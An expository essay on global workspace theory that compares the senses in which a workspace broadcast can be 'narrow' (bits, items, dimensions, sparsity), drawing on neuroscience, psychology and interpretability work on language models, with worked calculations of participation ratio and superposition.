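# Bandwidth and dimensionality of global workspace broadcasts in brains and neural networks

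## What is a global workspace, and in what senses can its broadcast be narrow?

Global workspace theory is an account of how the brain makes information available for general use. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set it out in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. On this account, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel, the global workspace, whose contents many of those processes can use. Broadcast is the step that makes one representation available to many readers at once. A reader is any process that takes input from the channel, such as a brain area, or a module or layer in an artificial network.

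Here, a face or a word is "conscious" when a person can report it, reason about it and act on it. This is conscious access, which philosophers distinguish from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes the importance of this distinction as still hotly debated. The width of the workspace concerns access, so knowing it would not settle whether anything is felt.

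Most writers on the theory describe the workspace as narrow, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some mean the number of things a person can hold in mind, and others mean a rate of information. In recent work on language models, it means the number of directions in a space of several thousand dimensions.

### From the blackboard to the theory

In *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars and his collaborators trace the theory to the question of how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness comes out of a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, parallel and of enormous capacity. Baars found his answer in early artificial intelligence.

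In the 1970s, a research programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, produced a speech-understanding system called Hearsay-II. The system divided the work among independent program modules, each with its own kind of knowledge about speech. No module could interpret a noisy utterance alone, so each posted its hypotheses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, where others could examine and revise them. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) presented the design both as a solution for speech and as a general framework for coordinating independent processes. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) put the vocabulary of the early blackboard recogniser at nearly 1,000 ordinary words, spoken amid echoes, mumbling and background noise.

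Baars applied this to the nervous system. The University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) reproduces passages in which he calls the workspace an "information exchange" between unconscious processors and compares it to a classroom blackboard and a television station. With no central executive to assign tasks, specialists compete or cooperate for access, and any that gains it can broadcast to every other specialist that can interpret the message.

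The blackboard and television comparisons imply different capacities. The blackboard in Hearsay-II held many rival hypotheses at once, so that the modules could weigh them in parallel, whereas a television channel shows one programme at a time. A shared memory therefore need not have a tight limit, and the idea of one came from psychology. Baars and colleagues point out that researchers have documented the small capacity of conscious perception since the nineteenth century, and they put it at one to four unrelated items per conscious moment. They also hold that only one global broadcast can occur in any 100 to 200 milliseconds, because two would interfere with each other. They write that the limited capacity has not yet been satisfactorily explained, and suggest that it may be a biological trade-off for global access.

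### The neuronal version

Ten years after Baars's book, *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposed how neurons might implement a global workspace. It divided the brain into two computational spaces. One is a set of specialised processors, from the first visual area of the cortex up to regions that extract meaning. The other is the workspace, a population of neurons with long-range axons that exchange signals with distant parts of the cortex. These neurons are mixed in with the others across many regions, but are more common in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

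Many processors send signals towards the workspace, but only some signals get in. Workspace neurons project back to the processors, amplifying the output of some and extinguishing that of others. The active subset of workspace neurons inhibits the rest, so the workspace holds only one representation at a time, whereas several can coexist in the processors.

The 1998 paper included a small simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The network had four units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names, with stronger connections from word to name than from ink to name. Reading the word needed no workspace activity. When the task switched to naming the ink, the network at first made errors. Negative reward then raised a vigilance signal, and workspace activity varied for about 30 trials before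 settling into a pattern that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units. Many simulated neurons carried this pattern, but it encoded only a choice between two inputs, which is one bit of information.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001) described the workspace as a common "communication protocol" through which modules with no direct link can use each other's contents. In their account it has no fixed border, because only a fraction of the neurons with the right connections take part at any one time. Mashour and colleagues describe entry into the workspace as ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining burst of coordinated activity that many experiments have studied. They also use the word "bottleneck" for a densely connected core of parietal and prefrontal areas through which signals between other regions can pass. We can't tell from this anatomy alone how many items or bits get through.

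The neuronal version of the theory has a stricter capacity limit than Baars's version. In his Collège de France lecture *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) lists as one of the theory's predictions that only one mental object can be processed consciously at a time, while any other has to wait. He also identifies the content of consciousness with the set of active workspace neurons, taken "as a vector".

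### Vectors and transformers

A vector is a list of numbers. The firing rates of 1,000 neurons at one instant form a vector, which can also be treated as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space corresponds to a pattern, such as "neuron 3 fires strongly, neuron 17 half as strongly, the others not at all", and distance along the direction gives the strength of the pattern. One neuron can take part in many patterns, so the number of things a population can represent need not equal its number of neurons. The same is true of artificial networks, with the activity of units in place of firing rates.

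A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of fixed length, often several thousand numbers. This vector is the residual stream at that token's position. It passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) calls the residual stream a shared memory for all the layers. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model samples the next token using these scores.

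Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there to the current stream. The second is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. The stream resembles a workspace because layers add to it instead of replacing it, so layer 40 can still read what layer 10 wrote.

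### Five senses of "narrow"

Popular accounts of the theory slide easily from one meaning of narrowness to another. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast*, writes that people can be conscious of only one or a few items at a time, and a few sentences later that unconscious processing makes up for a "dearth of neural bandwidth". The first is a count of things and the second a rate of information. At least five quantities go by the same name:

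- Few bits per second: the channel has low bandwidth. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a channel that settles ten such questions each second carries ten bits per second.
- Few items: the workspace has a small capacity. The count depends on what makes up one item. A coffee cup on a table is one thing to the person who sees it, although Baars and colleagues describe the percept as an object overlaid with colour, texture and reflectance from several visual maps.
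- Few dimensions: the patterns of activity all lie in or near a small linear subspace, as the dots on a sheet of paper lie in a plane inside a three-dimensional room.
- Few active features: the code is sparse. The system has a large stock of features, each with its own direction, and only a handful are active at any moment.
- A small share of total activity: the workspace contents account for little of the variation in the network, most of which belongs to processing that never enters the workspace.

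Baars and colleagues in effect rely on the difference between two of these senses, the number of items and the bandwidth. Francis Crick and Koch had suggested that the claustrum, a highly connected brain structure, might serve as the workspace. Baars and colleagues doubt it because the claustrum seems to lack the spatial bandwidth of the sensory cortex, which lets a person see a single faint star on a dark night. They want a workspace that holds only one to four items but has high bandwidth. These requirements are compatible because a single item can take many bits to specify. For example, specifying which of a million points in the visual field holds the star takes about 20 bits.

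### Measuring dimensions

Of the five quantities, the number of dimensions most needs a formula, because real activity is noisy and nearly always varies slightly in every direction. Researchers therefore usually measure the effective dimensionality, the number of independent directions that capture most of the variation.

The calculation starts from many recorded patterns. From these one computes the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the patterns vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ is the amount of variance along one of these directions. The participation ratio combines them into a single number:

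PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the activity of three units has a total variance of 6, spread equally across all directions, the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2, and the ratio is 36/12 = 3. If all the variance lies along one direction, the eigenvalues are 6, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 36/36 = 1. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because the activity varies in all three directions but so unevenly that they count as two.

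The participation ratio barely reflects low-variance directions, even when they carry useful information. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 0.1 each, the ratio is about 1.2. If noise is low, a reader tuned to the 99 weaker directions could still draw a lot of information from them. The ratio could similarly miss a workspace that accounts for a small share of total activity, so it matters whether an experimenter computes it over all the activity in a region or only over the part that readers use.

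### How the senses come apart

A one-dimensional signal can carry information at a high rate. One channel of a compact disc has 44,100 samples per second of 16 bits each, which gives 705,600 bits per second. Conversely, a high-dimensional signal can carry little information at a time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 units is active at any moment, and each is active equally often. The signal then has one active feature and carries just under 10 bits at a time, but its participation ratio is 999 because the activity is spread evenly across all the units over time.

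In an example closer to a language model, a vector of 4,096 numbers represents 100,000 features, each with its own direction in that space. At any moment, 25 of the features are active. Because there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some features overlap. This is called superposition.

There are 100,000!/(25! × 99,975!) ways to choose 25 directions out of 100,000. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 332, so the choice of set carries about 332 bits if every set is equally likely. If each active feature can also take one of 16 strengths, that adds 4 bits per feature, or 100 bits in all. The choice of set amounts to about 0.5% of the 65,536 bits needed to store 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each.

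This code, however, is about as wide as it can be in dimensions. The 25 directions active at one moment span at most 25 dimensions, but a different 25 are active the next moment, and over time the patterns can span all 4,096. If the directions are random and all features are active equally often and equally strongly, the participation ratio is about 3,900. An analyst who looked only for a small subspace would find none and might conclude that the channel was wide.

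Readers can still use such a code because so few features are active together. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. A reader that measures the vector along one feature's direction gets a value near 1 if the feature is active and near 0 if it is not, with an error of about 0.08 from the other active features. The largest false reading among the 100,000 candidates should be about a third, so a threshold of one half separates active features from inactive ones. With 2,500 features active at once, the typical error would rise to about 0.8, which is too large for the threshold to work.

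The number of items in a broadcast can also differ from the number of features. Suppose the same 25 features, instead of combining freely, always appear as one of a million fixed bundles, each representing a single situation. The feature count is still 25 and the participation ratio barely changes, but the vector now holds one item, and the choice of bundle carries about 20 bits.

| Code | Active features | Items | Bits per choice | Participation ratio |
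|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number with 16 bits of precision | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| One active unit out of 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 999 |
| 25 of 100,000 directions, in any combination | 25 | up to 25 | 332 | about 3,900 |
| One of a million fixed bundles of 25 directions | 25 | 1 | 20 | about 3,900 |

Converting bits per choice to bits per second requires knowing how quickly the choice changes. Baars and colleagues propose that the brain makes one broadcast every 100 to 200 milliseconds. At that pace, the free choice of 25 directions would carry about 1,700 to 3,300 bits per second if the whole set changed with every broadcast. The rate would be much lower if most of the set stayed the same from one broadcast to the next.

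The figure of 25 comes from Anthropic's study of its language model Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The study identifies a set of activations, the J-space, with about 25 directions meaningfully active at a time. The full collection of directions may span the entire residual stream, but the J-space part of the activity never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, stress that the J-space is a sparse set of directions, not a linear subspace. They compare the 25 directions with the three or four slots usually estimated for human working memory, but doubt the comparison because several of the 25 may be facets of a single object or scene. In the terms used here, they suspect that Claude is closer to the fixed bundles than to the free combinations.

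Asking how narrow a global workspace has to be therefore means asking at least five questions, and a measurement that answers one may reveal little about the others. For example, a person's ability to report four letters from a display is evidence about items, while a low participation ratio in a cortical recording is evidence about dimensions. Researchers can ask which of the five quantities is small, and by how much, in brains, in networks built to contain a workspace and in trained language models. It is harder to find out which of them has to be small for many readers to use the same contents, and what detail is lost when rich information takes that form.

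## Does sending information to many readers require a compact representation?

Making a message available to more readers does not use more of the sender's bandwidth. A radio station transmits the same signal whether a thousand people tune in or a million, because each listener receives a copy. In information theory, when a sender transmits one common message over several links that differ only in how noisy they are, the highest reliable rate is the capacity of the noisiest link, so adding a reader lowers that rate only if the new link is noisier than all the others.

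A workspace could therefore be global without being narrow, and any need for narrowness must come from something other than copying. If global access does limit capacity, as Baars and colleagues suggest, there are four likely reasons: a wider channel requires more wiring and learning, readers need a common format, contents present at the same time interfere with each other, and a body can carry out only one plan at a time.

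### What width costs the readers

A sender can broadcast the same signal to more readers without extra work, but each reader needs connections to every line it uses. Suppose 100 readers each convert a vector of 4,096 numbers into 128 numbers of their own. Each reader needs 4,096 × 128 connections, about 524,000, and together they need 52 million. A channel of 256 numbers would cut the total to 3.3 million. The number of connections is proportional to the number of readers times the width of the channel, so a system with a fixed supply of wiring can add readers only if it narrows the channel or lets each reader use fewer lines. Wiring is limited in the brain because long-range axons take up space and use energy. This is a reason to have fewer lines but not to send fewer bits, since 4,096 lines need the same wiring whether they carry 25 active features or 4,096 unrelated numbers.

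Width also makes learning harder. The simplest useful reader is linear, meaning that it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With d inputs, it can divide d + 1 patterns into two groups in every possible way, unless the patterns all lie in one hyperplane. A reader with 4,096 inputs can therefore fit 1,000 training examples even if their labels are random, so a perfect score on those examples does not guarantee that it will classify the next one correctly. With ten inputs, a perfect score on 1,000 examples would be strong evidence that the reader had learned a rule that applies to new examples.

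This freedom is also useful, because a reader that can divide patterns in many ways can learn whatever distinction it needs. Neuroscientists have used these two effects to draw opposite conclusions about how the prefrontal cortex should represent a task.

### Many distinctions or easy generalisation

Take two facts about a monkey's situation: which of two sets of rules applies (the context) and whether a reward is coming (the value). If one neuron signals context and another signals value, the four possible situations lie at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the two contexts or the two values, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other. A reader needs that diagonal division if the right response depends on whether exactly one of the facts holds, a relation called exclusive or (XOR).

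A third neuron that responds to the combination of context and value raises one diagonal pair out of the plane and lowers the other. A linear reader can then split the four situations into two pairs in all three possible ways. Neuroscientists call such responses nonlinear mixed selectivity. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixed codes are high-dimensional and let a linear reader generate a huge number of responses. They argue that highly specialised neurons produce low-dimensional codes, which rule out responses that depend on several variables at once.

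High dimensionality can limit generalisation. If every situation has its own random pattern, a reader that has learned to recognise the context in rewarded situations can only guess it in unrewarded ones. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues measured dimensionality and generalisation in the same neurons. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all ways of dividing the experimental conditions into two equal groups, and it resembles a measure that Rigotti and colleagues used in 2013. Cross-condition generalisation performance is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. They call a variable abstract if this accuracy is higher than it would be if the conditions were arranged randomly.

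Codes that do well on one measure usually do worse on the other, but one code can do well on both. For example, the four situations could lie at the points (x, y, εxy), where x is +1 or −1 for the context, y is +1 or −1 for the value, and ε is the strength of the third neuron's response. A reader that learns to tell the contexts apart only in rewarded situations (y = +1) will learn the direction (1, 0, ε). In those situations, its readings are ±(1 + ε²). In unrewarded situations, the third coordinate changes sign, so the readings shrink to ±(1 − ε²).

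With ε = 0.5 the reading falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign, so the reader still generalises. Another reader can solve XOR from the third neuron alone, with a signal half as strong as those for context and value. The participation ratio of this code is about 2.5. It is 2 for the flat square and 3 when ε = 1, where the points form a regular tetrahedron and generalisation fails completely. Bernardi and colleagues call the intermediate case a distorted square, and in their simulations both measures stayed high over a surprisingly wide range of distortions.

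Their recordings from two monkeys are consistent with this account. The animals saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it, and only some correct responses earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning. The four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex).

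Before these areas could respond to the next image, decoders averaged 70 to 75% accuracy over the 35 splits, where chance is 50%. Context and value were also abstract in all three areas. Simulated codes with the same level of generalisation but no distortion all scored lower on the 35 splits. Once the image had appeared, average accuracy in the three areas rose to 88 or 89%. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on all conditions could then identify the context about 90% of the time, but a decoder trained on some conditions was at chance on the others. Although the area carried a lot of information about context, whether a new reader could use it depended on how it was arranged.

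The link to behaviour is weaker. Generalisation for context fell significantly on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding did not. But the average drops in the two prefrontal areas were similar, at about 0.07 for generalisation and 0.05 to 0.06 for ordinary decoding. The estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as noisy, which may be why only the drop in generalisation was significant.

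Learning can move a neural population from a high-dimensional code towards a lower-dimensional one. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting with the animals' first session on a new XOR rule. The animals saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond, and only the combination predicted whether a reward would follow. At first, decoders could read out the colour, the shape and the combination. Later, the colour and the shape became harder to decode, but the combination did not. The share of variance along the most variable direction rose from 47% to 58%.

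The team then introduced pink and khaki stimuli that played the same roles as blue and green. At first, a neuron's preference between the old colours did not predict its preference between the new ones. By the end, the two preferences had a correlation of 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

These animals practised one task structure for weeks, and the code gradually lost information they no longer needed. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex might keep a high-dimensional code when an animal must perform several conflicting tasks. A workspace with many readers is closer to that case, because a distinction that is irrelevant to one reader may be essential to another.

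### What a common format requires

Dehaene and Naccache's "communication protocol" requires that readers can rely on what a pattern means. Geometrically, a variable should have roughly the same direction regardless of what else is happening, so a reader that has learned the direction once can keep using it. This restricts how a code arranges its variables but barely limits how many it can have. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a population can represent as many variables in an abstract format as it has neurons.

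*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to make the common format compact by discarding detail. The nodes of a global workspace might communicate only through coarse-grained variables, provided that these variables predict one another. Coarse-graining maps many microscopic states onto one large-scale state. For example, the average firing rate of 100 neurons stays nearly the same when individual spikes shift at random. Communication through such variables would explain why a person has no access to the activity of single neurons. Chang and colleagues call the link to workspace theory speculative, and they do not derive a size for the channel. However, their wider theory, which concerns experience as well as access, associates a larger set of possible states with richer conscious contents.

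### How active features interfere

With 25 features active in 4,096 dimensions, interference between them is small, but it grows as more become active. Suppose k features are active, and each adds a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in d dimensions. A reader for one of them takes the dot product of the total with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The feature itself contributes exactly 1. Each of the other k − 1 active features contributes its overlap with that direction, which is positive as often as negative and has a variance of 1/d. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up, and the typical error is

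√((k − 1)/d)

If d is 4,096 and the system has a stock of 100,000 features, a reader with a threshold of one half performs as follows:

| Active features | Typical error | Inactive features wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 250 | 0.25 | about 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 15,000 |

The number of features that can safely be active, k, depends on how many features the readers must monitor. k has to stay under about d/(8 ln n), which is 44 here, to keep the false readings across all n features below one half. For a reader that monitors a single feature and can tolerate a 2% error rate, k could be 250.

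Lowering the number of dimensions increases the error. If the same 25 features share 256 dimensions instead of 4,096, the typical error rises from 0.08 to 0.31. The error stays small when few features are active compared with the number of dimensions.

Sparsity is necessary only when features outnumber dimensions, as in the superposition that researchers describe in language models. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, which do not overlap, so a system's readers can detect up to 4,096 features even when all are active. The result for random directions is also pessimistic, since training could give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together.

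### Fewer dimensions for a cleverer reader

A more elaborate reader needs fewer dimensions. This follows from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed in the mid-2000s. Its central result is that if only k of n features are active, about a constant times k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover exactly which features are active and how strong each one is.

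The formula reflects the number of possible sets of active features. Picking out one set of k features from n takes roughly k log₂(n/k) bits when k is much smaller than n, so the number of dimensions needed grows almost in proportion to k but only slowly with n. To find the active set, the reader chooses the combination of features with the smallest total strength among all those that add up to the observed vector. For random directions and no noise, the formula's constant is close to 2 with natural logarithms, so somewhat more than 400 dimensions are enough for 25 active features out of 100,000. Doubling the total to 200,000 features adds only about 35 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, this method could recover about 300 active features, compared with 44 for the simple threshold.

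However, this search involves all 100,000 candidates and usually takes many steps, whereas a dot product takes one. By the threshold formula, simple readers need about 2,300 dimensions for the same 25 features. This is a reason to keep the channel wide and its activity sparse when a system has many simple readers. A compact channel suits a system with a few readers that have enough computing power to decode it.

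### One object, one task

Readers can detect every active feature correctly and still mistake which features belong to which object. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) gives the example of a display with a red car and a grey house. The display activates the features for red, grey, car and house, but nothing in that set indicates which object is red. Psychologists call this the binding problem. The brain can avoid it by attending to one object at a time or by giving each combination of features its own representation. With 10 colours and 1,000 kinds of object, the second option would take 10,000 features instead of 1,010. Reusing features for different objects is therefore a reason to hold few items at once, however many dimensions the channel has.

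Musslick and Cohen extend the argument to tasks. Suppose a network that can name the colour of a printed word and read the word aloud must also learn to point to a location that depends on the word. It can learn this faster by reusing its existing representation of words. But if it then has to name the colour and point at the same time, the active word representation also prompts it to read the word aloud, which interferes with naming the colour. Learning a separate word representation for pointing would avoid this conflict but take longer. Citing modelling work, they argue that even modest sharing of representations drastically limits how many tasks a network can perform at once, and that adding units does little to help. On this view, mental control keeps people to one task at a time because their tasks share representations, not necessarily because control itself has a small capacity.

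Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when sharing is worthwhile. Their model agent can learn a shared representation quickly and do its tasks one after another, or learn separate representations slowly and do them together. Every correct task earns one unit of reward, but when the agent works serially it loses C units on the second task, 2C on the third, and so on. Let α be the number of tasks in a trial, and let r be the expected number of successes with separate representations divided by the number with shared ones, with later successes discounted. The agent is indifferent between the two when

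C = 2E[α](1 − r) / E[α(α − 1)]

where E stands for the average over trials. In their simulations 70% of trials had one task, and two, three and four tasks made up 10% each, which simplifies the formula to C = 1.6(1 − r). If slow learning halves the successes within the agent's horizon, sharing pays as long as C is below 0.8. If it costs only a tenth of them, the limit drops to 0.16. The simulated agent preferred shared representations over a large range of settings, even where separate ones would have earned more in the long run. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same tension between fast learning and multitasking in deep convolutional networks, which process images.

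The contents of a workspace are the most widely shared representations, and Musslick and Cohen note that general-purpose representations carry the greatest risk of conflict. But conflict arises only when two tasks need the shared units to represent different things at the same time, so many readers can use one pattern without interfering with each other. This supports a limit on the number of items or tasks, though the pattern for each could still be very detailed. The limit also depends on experience, because practicing two tasks together can separate their representations. In people, such practice can reduce or even remove the interference.

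### One choice of action

A person cannot turn left and right at once, so at some point the brain has to settle on one action. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely actions takes only 10 bits. The 1998 workspace model places this selection in the workspace, but the need for a single action does not show that it happens there. The workspace could send out a rich broadcast, and the selection could then happen among the readers that control movement.

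In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Their prefrontal neurons first carried precise information about the numbers and their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional subspace that did not depend on the particular numbers and generalised to new pairs. This simplification came before any intention to act. But a same-or-different judgement has only two possible answers, so its representation would be simple regardless of how many readers used it.

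### A few variables at a time

In *The Consciousness Prior*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2017) gave a reason for compact representations that doesn't depend on the number of readers. In machine learning, a prior is an assumption about the world that a designer builds into a learner before it sees any data. Bengio proposed the assumption that statements about just a few abstract variables can be true and useful. For example, when a pile of blocks topples, it is very hard to predict where each block will land, but often easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

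Bengio's design has a very high-dimensional state, h, which summarises everything the system currently represents. An attention mechanism selects a few elements of h and combines them into a much smaller conscious state, c, taking into account the previous c and random noise. Another network checks whether the statement in an earlier c fits the later h. Training on these checks should push the system to find variables that it can make short, reliable statements about. Bengio uses "conscious" to mean access consciousness.

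*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) uses a sparse factor graph to express the same idea. This kind of graph represents a probability distribution as a set of constraints that each involve only a few variables. A full table of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰, whereas 200 three-variable constraints take a total of 1,600 numbers. Each reasoning step then has to coordinate only the variables in one constraint or a few connected ones. The paper makes this assumption only for knowledge that people can put into words, so it gives no reason to expect perception or motor skill to pass through such a small state.

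A conscious state that involves only a few variables can still be one of many possible states. Bengio notes that the conscious state has to refer somehow to the variables it is about. Identifying four variables out of 100,000 takes about 62 bits, before specifying any of their values, so in that respect the conscious state he describes resembles a sparse code.

The 2017 paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open how the system should learn what to attend to. Bengio points out that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions would choose variables that are trivial to predict. He suggests that the agent's success at its own goals should ultimately guide the selection. If he is right about the structure of the world, a state with few variables would be useful even to a system with a single reader.

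## How much of what people perceive reaches conscious access?

Musslick and Cohen argue that sharing representations limits how many objects or tasks a system can handle at once, and people do show such limits. Psychologists have found that people can hold about four items in mind, make roughly one decision at a time and act on something like ten bits per second. Yet most people feel that they see a whole scene in detail, and researchers disagree about whether that feeling is right.

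### About four items

In a common test of visual working memory, viewers see a set of coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of about a second, the squares return with one marked, and viewers judge whether that square has changed colour. They rarely make mistakes with three squares but often do with eight.

A simple model turns their errors into a number of items. Suppose a viewer remembers K of the N squares. The marked square is among them with probability K/N, and in that case the viewer answers correctly. Otherwise the viewer guesses "changed" with probability g. This gives

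share of changes detected = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

share of false alarms = (1 − K/N)g

and subtracting one from the other leaves K/N. A viewer who detects 70% of the changes among eight squares, and reports a change on 20% of the trials without one, therefore remembers 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 squares.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many kinds of memory task in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). He concluded that young adults hold three to five chunks, about four on average, when they cannot rehearse or group the material. A chunk is whatever the person already knows as a unit, so a familiar word is one chunk and seven unrelated letters are seven chunks.

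Four chunks can hold very different amounts of information. Four squares in any of seven colours hold about 11 bits, while four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 hold about 53. George Miller observed in 1956 that the span of immediate memory is fairly constant in chunks but varies widely in bits. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel reported that people remember objects with four features, such as colour and orientation, just as well as objects with one. Later experiments found that extra features do make objects somewhat harder to remember.

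The figure of four also depends on how precise a memory has to be to count. In 2008 Paul Bays and Masud Husain asked people to judge which way an item had moved or turned, and precision fell with every added item, even from one to two. Perhaps people spread a limited resource over everything they try to remember, and at around four items the memories become too imprecise to pass the usual test.

A person could hold four items in a short-term store and bring them into the workspace in turn, which would reconcile Cowan's four with Dehaene's prediction that the brain consciously processes one object at a time. This is hard to test because experimenters usually average over many trials. The October 2026 review *Visual attention* raises this problem for claims that people can attend to two places at once. If attention goes to one place on some trials and to the other on the rest, it can look divided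 in the average.

### One decision at a time

Better evidence for a limit of one comes from experiments with two quick tasks in close succession. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the standard design, called the psychological refractory period. Two stimuli each require a separate response, and the experimenter varies the gap between them. The first response usually takes about the same time whatever the gap, but the second gets slower as the gap shrinks.

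In the usual explanation, each task consists of perception, a central decision and a response, and all of these can overlap between tasks except the two decisions. If these stages take 100, 200 and 150 milliseconds, either task alone takes 450. If the second stimulus comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the brain has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but cannot start the second decision until the first decision ends at 300. The second response then comes at 650 milliseconds, which is 600 after its stimulus instead of 450. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, there is no wait.

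By the same logic, making the second stimulus harder to perceive should add little delay at short gaps, because perception can finish during the wait, whereas a harder decision should delay the response by the full extra time. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, tested this by having people compare numbers while they also judged tones. They separately varied how the numbers were written, how close they were in size and how complex the response was. The results fitted a model in which perception and movement run in parallel with the other task but the central decision does not. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, made the order of the tasks unpredictable. Besides the bottleneck, they found signs that people actively prepare for each task, so the delay is not only time spent waiting for the other decision to finish.

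In attentional blink experiments, people watch a stream of about ten letters per second and have to pick out two targets. After identifying the first, they often fail to see the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds later, although they see it easily when they can ignore the first.

Sébastien Marti, Sigman and Dehaene produced both effects with the same stimuli in a 2012 paper, *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*. Participants responded as fast as they could to a sound and then to a visual target in a stream of distractors. They missed the target on some trials and responded to it late on others. Magnetic recordings showed the same early visual processing in both cases, but later activity was delayed on the slow trials and absent on the missed ones. Because the stimuli were identical, the difference had to come from the state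 of the brain. This fits a single stage that sometimes delays a target and sometimes loses it, though two separate limits that act at about the same time could produce a similar pattern.

The bottleneck may affect the processing of meaning as well as decisions. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes an experiment by Lien and colleagues in which people heard a tone and then saw a word, responding to the tone with a foot and to the word with a hand. When the word followed within 100 to 300 milliseconds, the hand response was slow, and a brain response that normally reflects how well a word fits its context was weaker and later.

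People seem not to notice these delays. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* found that attention was slow to select items for some time after an attentional blink, but viewers' confidence did not reflect the delay. The paper also cites a similar finding that people estimating their own response times leave out the wait caused by the refractory period. So when people feel they took something in immediately, that is weak evidence that it got through the central stage at that moment.

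### Ten bits per second

A stage that handles one decision at a time could still pass a lot of information with each decision. In 1952 W. E. Hick had people respond to one of up to ten lamps and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman repeated the experiment, measuring the choices in bits, and found that people gained information at a steady 5 bits per second. That rate depends on the task, however. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press with whichever finger had just felt a vibration, and they took hardly longer to choose among eight fingers than between two.

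Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of this kind from the better part of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They define the information in behaviour as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do next, in bits, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the task and everything that has happened so far. The remainder is noise. In a task that a person performs without errors it is zero, so one only has to work out how unpredictable the correct actions are.

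An advanced typist, for example, copies 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. This estimate leaves out the force and exact timing of each keystroke because they don't change the text. Zheng and Meister note that typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

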